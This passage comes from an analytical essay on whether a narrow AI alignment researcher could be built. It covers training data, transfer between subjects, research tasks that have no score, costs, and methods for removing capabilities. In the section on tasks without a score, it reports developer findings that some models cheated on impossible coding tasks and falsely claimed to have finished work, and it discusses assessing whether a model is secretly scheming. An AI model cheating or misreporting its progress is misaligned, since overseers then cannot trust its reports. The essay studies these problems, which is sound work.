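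Another way to cover the chain is to use several systems. Asta v0, an AstaBench agent that combines several models with custom tools, scored 68.8% on the end-to-end tasks, while the best agent with one general model in a ready-made scaffold scored 46.5%. Asta v0 also cost about $12.57 per problem, compared with $0.22 for the other agent. Specialised scaffolding can therefore help a lot, though the models inside Asta v0 were still broad.

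The chain argument is awkward for the narrow-researcher plan because a system can be too uneven to finish a research project and still be dangerous. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, observes that computers invert matrices at great speed while people still decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. These weak links slow down the benefits of AI, but they may not slow down the harm, because an attacker needs to break only one link. Jones gives the example of someone using a system with superhuman programming skill to hack a virology laboratory.

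### Too little alignment text

Nobody could train a capable language model on alignment research alone, because researchers haven't written enough of it. Even if the field had produced 50,000 papers and long posts averaging 10,000 tokens each, a generous estimate for such a young field, the total would be only 500 million tokens.

| Training text | Tokens | Compared with the alignment estimate |
|---|---|---|
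| Alignment research, rough estimate | 0.5 billion | 1 |
| One field in the Brazilian study of specialised web pages | 8.4 billion | 17 times |
| Galactica's scientific papers, textbooks and reference works | 106 billion | 212 times |
| Smallest training budget in Apple's study of specialists | 120 billion | 240 times |
| Code used to make Code Llama | 500 billion | 1,000 times |
| Meta's Llama 3.1, pretraining | about 15 trillion | 30,000 times |

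The conclusion would hold even if the estimate were off by a factor of ten. Apple's small models learned from far more text than the whole alignment literature might contain. A model trained only on alignment text could repeat it, but it would have too few examples of English, arithmetic or programming to learn them well.

The literature is also a poor record of how people do research. A paper presents the experiment that worked and the argument for it, but usually leaves out the weeks of failed runs, the discussion that ended a project, and the reason one idea seemed more promising than another. Kirgis and colleagues' agents were bad at deciding which ideas to pursue and when to end a project. Training on more papers would not necessarily teach a model to make these decisions well.

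This argument's weakness is that hardly anyone proposes training on alignment text alone. Leike's plan called for a system that knew machine learning. Such a system could also train on machine-learning papers, mathematics and code, which offer far more text. Developers can reuse text, as the Brazilian team did when it trained on its specialised pages seven times. They can also generate examples, as the A3 pipeline and the makers of activation oracles did. Reinforcement learning needs tasks and a scoring program but very little new text.

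However, adding neighbouring subjects to get enough data makes the system less narrow. A model trained on 500 billion tokens of code would know a great deal about operating systems, networks and security flaws. If it also read enough ordinary English to follow a researcher's instructions, it would learn something about persuading people. The shortage of data is therefore a strong reason to begin with broad training, but a much weaker reason to leave every ability in place afterwards, since, as Leike suggested, a developer could try to remove those the research doesn't need.

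### Transfer between subjects

Broad training would help even a specialist model if skills learned on one kind of text improved performance on another. There is fairly direct evidence that general text helps with specialised fields. Code Llama and all but the smallest of Apple's specialist models benefited from training on general text first.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* gives a historical example of the same effect. When large language models first became successful, training them to predict fairly unselected web text was enough to beat specialised models on many language tasks, even though nobody had designed the training for those tasks.

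Learning theory gives a reason to expect broad training to help. *On the Measure of a Model* (Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, 2025) extends a classical result about learning several related tasks together. For a single task with $m$ examples, the bound on the gap between a model's performance in training and on new cases shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{m}$. With $n$ related tasks, the bound falls by a further factor of about $\sqrt{n}$, as it would if the model could pool all $nm$ examples. By the same formula, $nm$ examples of the target task alone would give about the same bound. The result therefore favours broad training only where examples of the target task are scarce, as they are for alignment research, and the tasks are related. It does not show which subjects are related, and the paper reports no training experiment on that question.

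The evidence that training in code or mathematics improves reasoning elsewhere is less direct, because much of it comes from correlations between benchmark scores. Epoch AI compared how models ranked on pairs of benchmarks. The median correlation was 0.73, on a scale where 1 means that two benchmarks rank the models identically and 0 means that one ranking gives no information about the other. It was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two tests of mathematics, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. A model's rank in mathematics therefore predicts its rank in programming almost as well as it predicts its rank on another mathematics test.

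Epoch then looked for a common factor with principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of scores that explains the most variation. The first component explained about half of the variation in Epoch's data, and all the main weights were positive and of similar size. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found a stronger common factor with fewer models and benchmarks. Among eight benchmarks, all 28 pairwise correlations were positive. Across five benchmarks that 19 models had completed, the first component explained 90% of the variation, compared with the 40 to 60% that the general factor typically explains in human intelligence tests.

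These correlations don't prove that a good researcher has to be good at everything. Suppose a company has separate programming and chemistry teams that share no data or methods, and each improves its part of the model with every release. If four successive models score 20, 40, 60 and 80 on both subjects, the correlation is perfect even though training in one subject did nothing for the other. Newer models are usually trained with more computation and data, and companies train them for whatever customers want. Epoch warns that release date and computing power have a large effect on its correlations. Krakauer adds that language models from different companies learn from overlapping text and that laboratories train with known benchmarks in mind.

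The correlations also give little information about whether someone could build a narrow system, because almost every model on these benchmarks is general-purpose. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, would have had a superhuman score on one test and no score on the rest, so nobody would have entered it.

Greg Burnham's analysis for Epoch describes two possible explanations for why models do well at many different tasks, a "deep" world and a "contingent" one. In the deep world, one underlying ability determines how well a model does at apparently unrelated tasks, and developers can only improve that ability. A plan to build a narrow research model would then fail, because training it to do good research would also make it good at everything else. In the contingent world, there are many separate abilities, and developers improve them all because customers want them all. A laboratory could then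 train only the research skills.

Benchmark scores look almost the same in both cases, but some evidence helps tell them apart. Epoch found a smaller second component in the scores that was positive for tasks where a model operates software and negative for vision and advanced mathematics. The models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic had concentrated on programming agents, and its models were not exceptional at mathematics, where it had not made a similar investment. Epoch treats this as weak evidence for the contingent world, partly because the component was only borderline significant. It considers developers' heavy spending on training environments for particular industries stronger evidence, though developers might spend that money even if the training transferred well.

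Krakauer's data point the same way. The first component accounted for 92% of the variation among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, and 64% among those released from September 2024 onwards, when companies began to train models to reason at length. Reasoning models seem to have improved faster on hard mathematics and science than on broad recall. The correlation between HumanEval, a programming test, and MMLU-Pro, a test of difficult general knowledge, was only 0.04. But the 64% figure comes from four models, and Krakauer says a second factor can't be confirmed statistically. Hard mathematics and hard science could also group together because training in one helps with the other, so transfer may be strong between some subjects and weak between others.

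An experiment could separate the two explanations by training models of the same size with the same amount of computation, adding or removing one subject at a time from the training data, and testing the models on research. The equal-size studies came closest to this, but they did not test the models on research. Their results support a middle position, that both general training and later specialisation help.

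### Tasks without a score

For much of alignment research, no program can grade the results, so reinforcement learning has no automatic score to work from. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), Aleksandr Bowkis, Marie Buhl, Jacob Pfau and Geoffrey Irving of the UK AI Security Institute place research tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy. A crisp task, such as proving a theorem or writing code for an experiment, has clear criteria, and experts agree about the answer. In a fuzzy task, the criteria are hard to state and reasonable experts may disagree.

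Some fuzzy tasks are easy to supervise. It is hard to define what makes a picture a picture of a bus, but people can tell when they see one. Supervision is seriously difficult when a task has no clear criteria and human judgement is also systematically wrong. Bowkis and colleagues call these hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks. They give the example of the luminiferous aether, the medium through which nineteenth-century physicists believed light travelled. Most physicists accepted it despite the lack of evidence, so a system rewarded for agreeing with them would have learned to assert that it existed.

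Alignment research has several such tasks. Developers can't safely put a powerful AI in a position to cause a catastrophe and see what it does, so they study substitutes, such as honesty tests or smaller models with a deliberately planted flaw. Researchers then have to judge how much these substitutes show about the real system. They also have to decide which lines of research deserve more effort, and combine many findings into an overall safety assessment, which Bowkis and colleagues define as an estimate of the probability that the next AI system is not secretly pursuing its own aims.

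Combining evidence is easy to get wrong because findings often depend on the same assumption. Suppose that each of ten papers would by itself halve the odds that a new model is scheming, and that the odds start out even. If the papers are independent, the probability of scheming falls to about 0.1%. If all ten rely on one unproven theory of how the model works, they may provide no more evidence than one paper, which would leave the probability at 33%. An assessment that treated them as independent would then be badly wrong, even if every paper were correct within its stated assumptions.

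A narrow system can't learn these tasks directly by reinforcement learning because there is no reliable reward. If human approval is used instead, the system learns to produce work that reviewers approve of, and where reviewers make systematic mistakes, the training removes only the errors they would notice. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* describes studies in which reviewers judged research ideas from a language model to be more novel than those of human researchers, though less feasible. When experts carried out the projects, the advantage in novelty disappeared and reviewers rated the finished human projects higher, so a system trained on the initial ratings would have learned to write proposals that only looked better.

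One possible reason to favour broad training is that a general model reads arguments, reviews, failed theories and corrections in many fields, and might acquire judgement from them that nobody knows how to reward. Some people also expect reinforcement learning on a growing range of checkable tasks to improve performance on tasks that can't be checked. Bowkis and colleagues doubt this. General models do well at some fuzzy tasks, such as writing, but people judge writing fairly well, and developers train models on those judgements. Success at writing therefore doesn't show that training on checkable tasks transfers to tasks that people judge poorly.

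The alternative is to train on a checkable task that closely resembles the one that matters. For example, a developer could train a model to predict the results of existing honesty tests, hoping that it would learn to design better ones. The model might learn a lot about what makes AI systems lie. But if the existing tests don't measure honesty reliably, it could learn their mistakes. Checking whether the skill had transferred would require a way to grade the new tests, which developers don't have.

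Developers could also try to improve the grading with scalable oversight, a group of methods that divide a hard judgement into easier ones. In debate, two AI systems argue over a claim until a person can decide it by judging a single point. Bowkis and colleagues argue that some of the smaller questions, such as how relevant an experiment on a flawed small model is to a much larger one, remain matters of judgement. They also argue that existing methods have no good way to recombine answers whose errors are related, as in the example of the ten papers. Dividing the task still helps if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but it is unclear how often that is true in alignment research.

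General models already show some of these failures. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' reports that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time on coding tasks that were impossible to complete honestly, and that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished a task in 29% of samples. In the open-ended experiment by Kirgis and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.8 evidently lacked a researcher's sense of when to start again, despite its broad training.

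The lack of a score therefore explains why a narrow system would be hard to train, but it does not show that a general one would succeed. Bowkis and colleagues' argument applies to any agent trained on flawed human judgements, whatever else it knows and even if it is not trying to sabotage the work. General models might make the problem worse when many copies work together. The copies share weights and training data, so their mistakes are likely to be related, and they can produce more research than people have time to check.

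Leaving the fuzzy tasks to people and using AI only for the crisp ones would still leave the AI with fuzzy decisions, because crisp tasks contain them too. In the early stages of automation, as Bowkis and colleagues describe them, people set the research directions and judge what the results mean. OpenAI says its people still do this work, and the arrangement resembles the one in the ten-step example that finished 51% of projects. But an agent that searches for misbehaviour in another model has to choose which behaviours to look for, how to build the test and how to interpret an ambiguous transcript. It might even give the test file a name that reveals its purpose to the model being tested, a mistake that a human researcher would be unlikely to make or to look for. People who took over only the visibly difficult steps would still be relying on the system's judgements in the others.

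## What economic reasons favour one general model?

Even if a narrow researcher is technically feasible, somebody has to pay for it, and most of the cost comes before anyone uses the system. Economists call this a fixed cost, because it is the same for ten users as for ten million. If training costs $F$, running the model costs $c$ per user, and $N$ people use it, the average cost per user is

$$\frac{F}{N} + c$$

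A company that sells one model to millions of customers can spread the cost of training across all of them, so the training cost per customer is small. A company couldn't do that with a model for alignment researchers alone, because probably only hundreds of people worked full time on technical AI safety in 2025.

General models also benefit from economies of scope, which exist when making two products together costs less than making them separately. If $C(R,G)$ is the cost of supplying both research help $R$ and everything else $G$, the condition is

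$$C(R,G) < C(R,0) + C(0,G)$$

Language models meet this condition. A model that writes software for a bank and a model that runs alignment experiments both need English, arithmetic and Python. A company that trained the two separately would pay for that shared knowledge twice.

### The cost of building from scratch

*The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) estimates that GPT-4's final training run cost about $40 million, including energy and hardware depreciation. Costs for the largest models had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, and three more years at that rate would bring the figure to about $550 million. Actual growth seems to have been a little slower. In *The price of the frontier*, Poleg charts estimates from Epoch AI's database up to July 2026 and finds roughly tenfold growth since GPT-4, which implies about $400 million.

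Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to the final training runs of released models. The rest paid for trial runs at various scales, synthetic data, basic research and models that OpenAI never released.

A newcomer can skip some of this exploration by learning from the leaders. When two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, went public in January 2026, they disclosed that they had spent $141 million and $216 million respectively on research computing in twelve months. Each released several models in that time, so these sums could probably pay for one specialised model and the experiments leading up to it.

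The table divides these costs first among 1,000 alignment researchers, which is a generous guess, and then among ten million customers of a general model. The costs cover only computing, so salaries and data would add to them.

| Way of building the model | Computing cost | Per user, 1,000 users | Per user, 10 million users |
|---|---|---|---|
| A year of research at OpenAI's 2024 scale | $5 billion | $5 million | $500 |
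| One frontier final run | about $400 million | $400,000 | $40 |
| A year of research at Z.ai's scale | $216 million | $216,000 | $22 |
| A year of research at MiniMax's scale | $141 million | $141,000 | $14 |
| Tuning an existing frontier model, at 2% of its final run | $8 million | $8,000 | $0.80 |

Few research groups could pay the larger sums in the third column. Four Canadian projects in an alignment programme led by the UK AI Security Institute will each receive up to $165,000 a year (Brooks, 2026, *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*). One user's share of a MiniMax-sized effort would take about 85% of such a grant. Heavy use of general models is also expensive: the median in OpenAI's research organisation is more than $600 a day, or about $150,000 over 250 working days. By that standard, a separate model might be affordable if it were as good, but its users would still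 have to pay the running costs.

Philanthropic budgets have grown enough to change part of this comparison. According to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, Coefficient Giving, the largest funder in the field, committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. Not all of this pays for technical research, and the totals leave out other funders and the companies' own safety teams. A year of computing at MiniMax's scale would have taken 84% of the foundation's 2024 budget but would take at most 14% of its 2026 one. In 2026 the foundation also approved a $160 million grant for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. OpenAI's research computing for 2024 would still cost about five times what the foundation expects to commit in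 2026.

Companies that build general models spend far more than Coefficient Giving, which expects to commit about $1 billion in 2026. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, or about $1 billion every nine days, up from $433 million in all of 2023. In May, Epoch estimated annual revenue per employee at roughly $14 million for Anthropic and $6.5 million for OpenAI, so about 70 Anthropic employees account for $1 billion in revenue a year.

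### Why tuning is so much cheaper

Training computation grows roughly in proportion to the amount of text a model processes. A pretraining run goes through trillions of tokens because the network starts with no knowledge of language. A model that already knows English and Python needs far fewer examples to adapt to a new job. The 58 billion tokens in the Brazilian study of continued training were about 0.4% of the 15 trillion that Meta used to pretrain Llama 3.1. Seven passes through the entire alignment literature would come to about 0.02%, based on my earlier generous estimate of its size.

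The 2% in the table is OpenAI's 2022 figure for InstructGPT. More recent examples suggest that some kinds of tuning now cost much less. Denain and Wu assume that one type of GPU rents for $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. At that price, the 90 GPU-hours used to train the larger activation oracle would have cost $135 to $270.

Tuning a model to do alignment research would be more expensive, because its developers would want it to carry out long projects and not only answer a new type of question. They would probably use reinforcement learning, and each attempt at a research task could take hours. At the $22 per agent-hour that Anthropic's agents cost in April 2026, 100,000 one-hour attempts would cost $2.2 million and a million would cost $22 million. That is 0.6% and 5.5% of a $400 million run, so the 2022 percentage is within the plausible range. I know of no developer that has published the cost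 of such a run, and writing and checking the tasks might cost more than the computing.

Once a general model exists, training a separate narrow model is cheaper only if it costs less than tuning the general one. If tuning costs 2% of what the general model cost to train, the narrow model's whole budget is about $8 million, including failed experiments. A purpose-built tool such as a probe costs far less than that, but a language model that can write code and read papers about as well as a frontier model would cost more.

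A specialised alignment researcher would therefore most likely be a general model with extra training and a scaffold, which is roughly what Leike planned for OpenAI in 2022. It would be specialised in that it does research better than its base model, but the extra training gives developers no reason to remove the base model's other abilities. Removing them would cost more and give the customer a less capable model.

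The choice of base also depends on who tunes it. Anthropic and OpenAI can train their strongest models further in any way they like. An outside group can do that only with open-weight models, whose developers let anyone download the weights. For a closed model, the group can use only the tuning the company offers.

### Building on last year's model

General models improve so fast that a specialist model soon has to compete with a much better general model than the one it was built from. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from more than 50 benchmarks into one score per model. Epoch AI found that 17 models led the index between February 2024 and June 2026, for a median of about seven weeks each. GPT-4 had earlier led for 352 days.

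The seven-week figure overstates how quickly a base model goes out of date, because Epoch AI counted any increase in the score as a change of leader, even when the difference was within the margin of error. The overall rate of improvement is more useful for planning. Epoch reports that the leading score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. For comparison, GPT-5 scored 150.0 and GPT-5.5, released eight months later, scored 158.6.

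An outside team also starts from behind. According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of 8 points since January 2026. If the frontier keeps its pace, the base model's gap in points after $t$ years is about

$$8 + 14t$$

A team that spends six months tuning and testing a specialist would release it on a base model 15 points behind the newest general model, about the difference between o1 (December 2024) and GPT-5.4 Pro (March 2026). After another year, the gap would be 29 points. The specialist's extra training would have to make up for the whole gap on research tasks. OpenAI's contest version of o1 lost its advantage to the next general model.

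The index measures general ability, and a 15-point gap need not mean an equal gap in research ability. The calculation also assumes that the team never changes its base model, but a team can apply its training data, tasks and tests to each new model. Anthropic did something similar when it moved its alignment agents to a newer Claude model between April and August. The tuned weights lose their value quickly, but the scaffold and benchmarks can stay useful across several models.

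The builder of a specialist pretrained from scratch would have to pay for another pretraining run to catch up. If each version stayed useful for a year, the builder would spend $141 million to $216 million annually.

### What the laboratories want

Laboratories already want AI that can do research, and they build that ability into their general models. Customers pay for programming ability, which also speeds up the laboratory's own experiments, so the same investment can serve both purposes. Epoch suggests that AI adoption may be one reason revenue per employee is still growing fast at companies this large, though rapidly rising demand would have a similar effect.

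OpenAI concluded around 2017 that progress came mainly from more computation, according to *An Alien Mind* by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026). It therefore sought far more computing power than it had planned for and concentrated on a few directions that would keep improving with scale. Pachocki says the company believed this was the only way to stay at the frontier.

Any separate model competes for computing power and staff with the few directions a lab prioritises. Pachocki gives mathematics as an example. He believes OpenAI could make its models "better at specifically mathematics research with additional focus", but it does not prioritise this because recursive self-improvement and automated alignment research seem more urgent. Recursive self-improvement means AI systems doing a growing share of the work of developing their successors.

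Pachocki's remark supports the economic explanation in one respect. If he is right, a laboratory can choose to improve one research skill more than others, which fits what Burnham calls the contingent world better than the deep one. Mowshowitz (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, a commentary that borrows the essay's title, similarly reads Pachocki as saying that companies can steer AI progress and have so far steered it largely towards self-improvement. But Pachocki describes no experiment to support his belief about mathematics. He is also talking about adding mathematical ability to a general model, and a developer might be able to do that without being able to build a specialised model that is good at mathematics but has little other knowledge.

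The essay also weakens the simplest economic explanation, that nobody has wanted to pay for an AI alignment researcher. OpenAI ranks automated alignment research above mathematics and lists building an automated AI researcher as part of its first goal. The company is paying for research ability, but it has much less reason to pay to make the system narrow. If a narrow system lowers the risk of a catastrophe, everyone benefits, including competitors, while the laboratory that builds it bears the extra cost and has a less useful product to sell. Economists call such a benefit a positive externality, and companies usually supply too little of anything that has one.

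Pachocki gives another reason to keep alignment work close to the main models. He says OpenAI's concrete progress on alignment has been closely tied to general progress in AI. His examples are training on human feedback, which was key to making early assistants, and monitoring a model's written reasoning, which became possible only after OpenAI had built reasoning models. A team that worked only on a narrow model might have missed both, or found them later. Pachocki is an executive who chose his own examples, and his company benefits from general progress, but economies of scope between alignment and general AI research are plausible.

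### The case for small, cheap specialists

The same arithmetic favours a specialised model when one job repeats often enough. If a general model costs $p_g$ per task, a small tuned model costs $p_s$, and tuning costs $T$, the small model saves money once the number of tasks $n$ satisfies

$$n(p_g - p_s) > T$$

If a laboratory wants to check ten million transcripts for signs of deception, a general model at one cent per transcript would cost $100,000, and a small model tuned for the task at a twentieth of a cent would cost $5,000. The small model would save money if it were accurate enough and cost less than $95,000 to tune. Alignment teams have many jobs like this, such as scoring answers or flagging conversations for review. A researcher who designs a new experiment every week has far fewer repeated tasks over which to recover the cost of tuning.

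Training costs are also falling for anyone who doesn't need the very best model. Epoch estimates that DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model released in April 2026, took $9.7 \times 10^{24}$ arithmetic operations to train, while GPT-5 took $6.6 \times 10^{25}$, nearly seven times as many. The two have almost the same score on the index, 149.7 and 150.0, although GPT-5 came out eight months earlier. Denain and Wu convert operations into money with the formula

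$$\text{cost} = \frac{\text{operations}}{\text{peak speed} \times \text{utilisation} \times 3600} \times \text{price per chip-hour}$$

A chip's peak speed is the most operations it can do per second, and utilisation is the share of that speed the run achieves. Assuming a peak of $9.89 \times 10^{14}$ operations per second, 25% utilisation and a price of $2.25 per chip-hour, DeepSeek's run would have cost about $25 million and GPT-5's about $167 million. The DeepSeek figure ranges from $12 million to $55 million, depending on the assumed prices and pretraining utilisation. The ratio between the two costs is a rough guide, because Epoch labels its estimate for GPT-5 speculative and DeepSeek may have used different chips. Neither figure includes the cost of the experiments beforehand.

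Developers can run fewer experiments by using distillation, which means training a model on the output of a stronger one. Denain and Wu cite a disclosure by Anthropic that MiniMax collected more than 13 million exchanges with Claude for this purpose. MiniMax also spent a larger share of its research computing on final runs than OpenAI did, about 23% compared with 10%, as one would expect of a company that can copy instead of exploring. Z.ai's share was only 12%, though, and Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to draw a conclusion. If a general model's developer agreed, a funder might make a small research model by distilling only research exchanges from the general one. The small model would depend on the general model for its abilities and would probably inherit some of its mistakes.

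Some economists expect much of the profit to go to specialisation. In *Paul Kedrosky Presents Us with the ECI*, DeLong discusses an estimate that the best model's lead over its competitors has shrunk from 26% to 6%. If so, he argues, general models are becoming a commodity, and the money will go to those who can adapt them to a customer's own data and procedures, a claim he attributes to Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella. His argument supports a market for specialised models, but these would be general models adapted for particular uses.

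Start-ups that sell research systems face the same costs. Sakana AI, for example, built AI Scientist around existing general models. A small company can improve a scaffold in weeks and switch to a better model when one appears. If it trained its own model, it would be competing with the companies that supply models to everyone else. A start-up that needs its own model could begin with an open-weight one, which would put it about four months behind the leading models.

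### What outside money could change

A philanthropic or public funder could pay the fixed cost without recovering it from users. If the funder expects a narrow researcher to make AI safer, 1,000 users may be enough, and cost per user is a poor measure of its value. By the figures above, Coefficient Giving could finance an effort at MiniMax's scale every year. It could not finance a frontier laboratory's whole research programme, but a narrow researcher might not need one.

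Money would do less to relieve the shortage of people. Coefficient Giving says that it is limited mainly by its own staff time, and that there are more promising projects than people to work on them. It encourages its grantees to pay higher salaries to compete for talent. Engineers who can pretrain a language model are in demand at companies that earn millions of dollars per employee, and a new laboratory would have to recruit some of them to build a product designed to be less capable than the one they work on now.

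An outside funder would have to keep paying for new versions of a specialised model as the old ones became obsolete. Using an open-weight base would make each version much cheaper but would start the project 8 points behind. A funder could instead pay a leading laboratory to tune a current model for alignment research, but the laboratory would have to decide that the work was worth its scarce computing power and staff. Pachocki's explanation suggests that OpenAI has to choose where to direct its attention as well as its money.

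Rules might do more than grants to create the missing market for narrow models. Pachocki wants governments or international bodies to enforce shared safety standards for continued development. If such standards made broad models more expensive to deploy, for example by requiring stricter security for any system with dangerous abilities, companies would have a reason to build narrower ones. This is my inference, and Pachocki does not propose standards based on breadth.

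Public funders could also test the economic explanation cheaply. Epoch estimates that OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model, took $5.5 \times 10^{23}$ operations to train. A run of that size costs about $1.4 million by Denain and Wu's formula, under the same assumptions as before. Twenty such runs, each with a different mix of subjects in its training data, would cost about $28 million, less than a fifth of the Resolution grant.

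## Can a general model be made narrow afterwards?

To turn a general model into a narrow researcher, a developer has to remove its dangerous abilities or stop it from using them. Researchers have become fairly good at removing factual knowledge, and have practised mostly on biology. A model that does alignment research can do without biology, but it has to program, train models and predict how AI systems behave, and those skills are much harder to separate from the dangerous ones.

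### Leaving a topic out of pretraining

The most direct method is to delete a topic from the pretraining data so that the model never learns it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this for biology that could help someone make a biological weapon. They compiled a list of technical terms from about 24,000 documents on the subject. For the main stage of pretraining, they removed every document containing two or more of these terms, 8.4% of the total. In a shorter final stage, one version of the pipeline used a small classifier to keep the flagged documents it judged harmless. The filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

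The team trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, with and without the filter, on the same number of tokens. It measured hazardous knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test that uses related but harmless questions as a stand-in for dangerous ones. Always picking the longest answer scored 46%, compared with 25% for blind guessing, so the team dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. It also made a second version in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. The team saw no loss from filtering on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading.

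The removal was also durable. A few hundred steps of further training usually undo a safeguard added after pretraining. The filtered models still resisted relearning the removed subject after 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of text about it, and further training on Wikipedia articles did not bring the knowledge back. But these models were weak. The team trained them only until they reached 50% on WMDP-Bio, and did not teach them to follow instructions. A much stronger model might infer some of the missing facts from the chemistry and general biology that the filter left in.

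Filtering whole documents throws away harmless text and misses short passages. GPT-2, for example, picked up some French from phrases quoted in English web pages. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) instead removed individual tokens, trying to delete medicine but keep biology in models of up to 1.8 billion weights. Their largest model predicted medical text only as well as an ordinary model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. With document filtering, the fraction was about one-thirtieth. The token-filtered model scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions, with no noticeable loss in biology, other sciences or non-scientific subjects. The effect grew with model size, which is encouraging for filtering frontier models.

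Filtering adds little to the cost of a training run, but it has to happen during pretraining, so a laboratory that wants one model trained on biology and one trained without it needs two runs. A frontier run costs roughly $400 million, and few laboratories would pay for a second one to serve alignment researchers. A laboratory that filtered biology out of its only model would lose customers in that field.

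### Confining a topic to removable parts

Gradient routing lets one training run produce both a general model and a narrow one. When a model predicts the next token badly, the training algorithm calculates an adjustment for every weight. Together, these adjustments are called the gradient. In *Gradient Routing* (2024), Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues blocked some of them depending on the text, so that chosen data changed only a chosen region of the network. Deleting that region afterwards removes much of what the model learned from the data.

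In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) tested an improved version on a 254-million-weight model trained on English Wikipedia. They reserved a small part of each layer for biology. Training on articles labelled as biology could change only that part. They switched the part off for some of the other articles, so the model learned to work without it. Training on the remaining articles, which they treated as unlabelled, could change any weight.

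After training, Shilov and colleagues set the reserved weights to zero. The model then predicted biology text badly, and its general performance matched that of an ordinary model trained with 5 to 6% less computation. The model needed 350 steps of further training on biology to recover, the same as a model whose developers had filtered biology and its neighbouring subjects out of the training data. A model treated with a common unlearning method recovered in 50 steps.

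The method also tolerates labelling mistakes, which matter a lot in a dataset of trillions of tokens. In a smaller experiment, the team removed Spanish from a model trained on English and Spanish children's stories. Even when the labels missed 40% of the Spanish text, the rest of the network learned no more from the missed text than an ordinary model would have learned from 2% of it. Once the reserved part begins to specialise in Spanish, unlabelled Spanish text mostly adjusts that part too.

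Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended the idea to several subjects at once. Their method, GRAM, adds small modules beside the main block in each layer, one per restricted subject. The output of a layer is

$$h_{\text{out}} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} m_i \, E_i(h_{\text{in}})$$

where $E_1$ is the main block, the other $E_i$ are the modules, and each $m_i$ is 1 if that part is switched on and 0 if it is off. The main block is always on. With modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, one training run gives 16 combinations of abilities. Roland and colleagues trained models of 50 million to 5 billion weights and found that switching off a module had nearly the same effect as filtering its subject out of the data. The general subjects suffered little. The removal resisted a modest amount of further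 training about as well as filtering did.

The cybersecurity result is limited because the module learned from research papers on security, while ordinary computer code stayed in the main training data. Roland and colleagues also measured how well the models predicted text, not whether they could break into a computer. The first limitation they list is that when a restricted ability overlaps heavily with a wanted one, "clean separation may be impossible regardless of method".

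### Unlearning in a finished model

Unlearning methods change the weights of an existing model, so a laboratory could in principle apply them to its current flagship model for a small fraction of the cost of pretraining. Gradient ascent, one of the simplest, adjusts the weights to make the model worse at predicting text on the unwanted topic. Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) scrambles the model's activations on that text and keeps them largely unchanged on other text.

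Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, compared nine unlearning methods with one of their own on three open models. They then gave each model the same further training on 250 million tokens of general instructions, with life-science material removed. The table shows some of the results for Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which has 35 billion weights. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Guessing scores 25% on either test.

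| Version of the model | WMDP-Bio | WMDP-Bio after further training | MMLU | MMLU after further training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.2 | 84.0 | 82.4 | 82.2 |
| Gradient ascent | 25.0 | Not reported | 28.1 | Not reported |
| RMU | 44.1 | 78.3 | 82.4 | 82.0 |
| Jin and colleagues' method, REX | 32.4 | 42.8 | 77.2 | 78.7 |

Gradient ascent destroyed the model's general abilities along with its knowledge of the topic. RMU left general knowledge intact, but nearly all the hazardous knowledge came back without any retraining on biology, which suggests that RMU had hidden the knowledge rather than erased it.

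REX works on models built as a mixture of experts, in which each layer contains many small subnetworks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. It moves the unwanted knowledge in four steps:

1. Count which experts the model uses more for hazardous text than for ordinary text, and add copies of the top eight in each layer.
2. Continue training on both kinds of text, so that hazardous text adjusts only the copies and ordinary text adjusts only the original experts. Train the router to send hazardous text to the copies.
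3. Cut out the copies and apply a light round of RMU to what is left.
4. For later training, put the copies back so they can absorb any further hazardous learning, and cut them out again before release.

A developer can keep the complete version for approved users. The loss of general ability was larger than the abstract suggests. Jin and colleagues report a change of less than 3 points in MMLU, but they compare the model before and after the copies are removed. Compared with the original Qwen3.5, the model lost 5.2 points. Biology and health subjects make up 15% of the test but accounted for more than half of the drop, so the loss is smaller for an alignment researcher. Durability also varied. On another model, Intern-S2, further training raised the hazard score from 29.6% to 55.0%, still far below the 82.0% that RMU reached.

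For cybersecurity, REX cut Qwen3.5's score on a similar multiple-choice test from 57.6% to 28.2%, and the score stayed there after further training. MMLU fell by less than 2 points. The model appears to have lost its security knowledge while remaining broadly capable, which is what the narrow-researcher plan needs. But the team tested general knowledge, common sense, arithmetic and instruction-following, not programming. Cybersecurity may also overlap with other abilities, since removing it from Gemma 4 cut the score on arithmetic word problems from 71.4% to 53.6%, although further training restored most of the loss.

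### Distilling a specialist from a generalist

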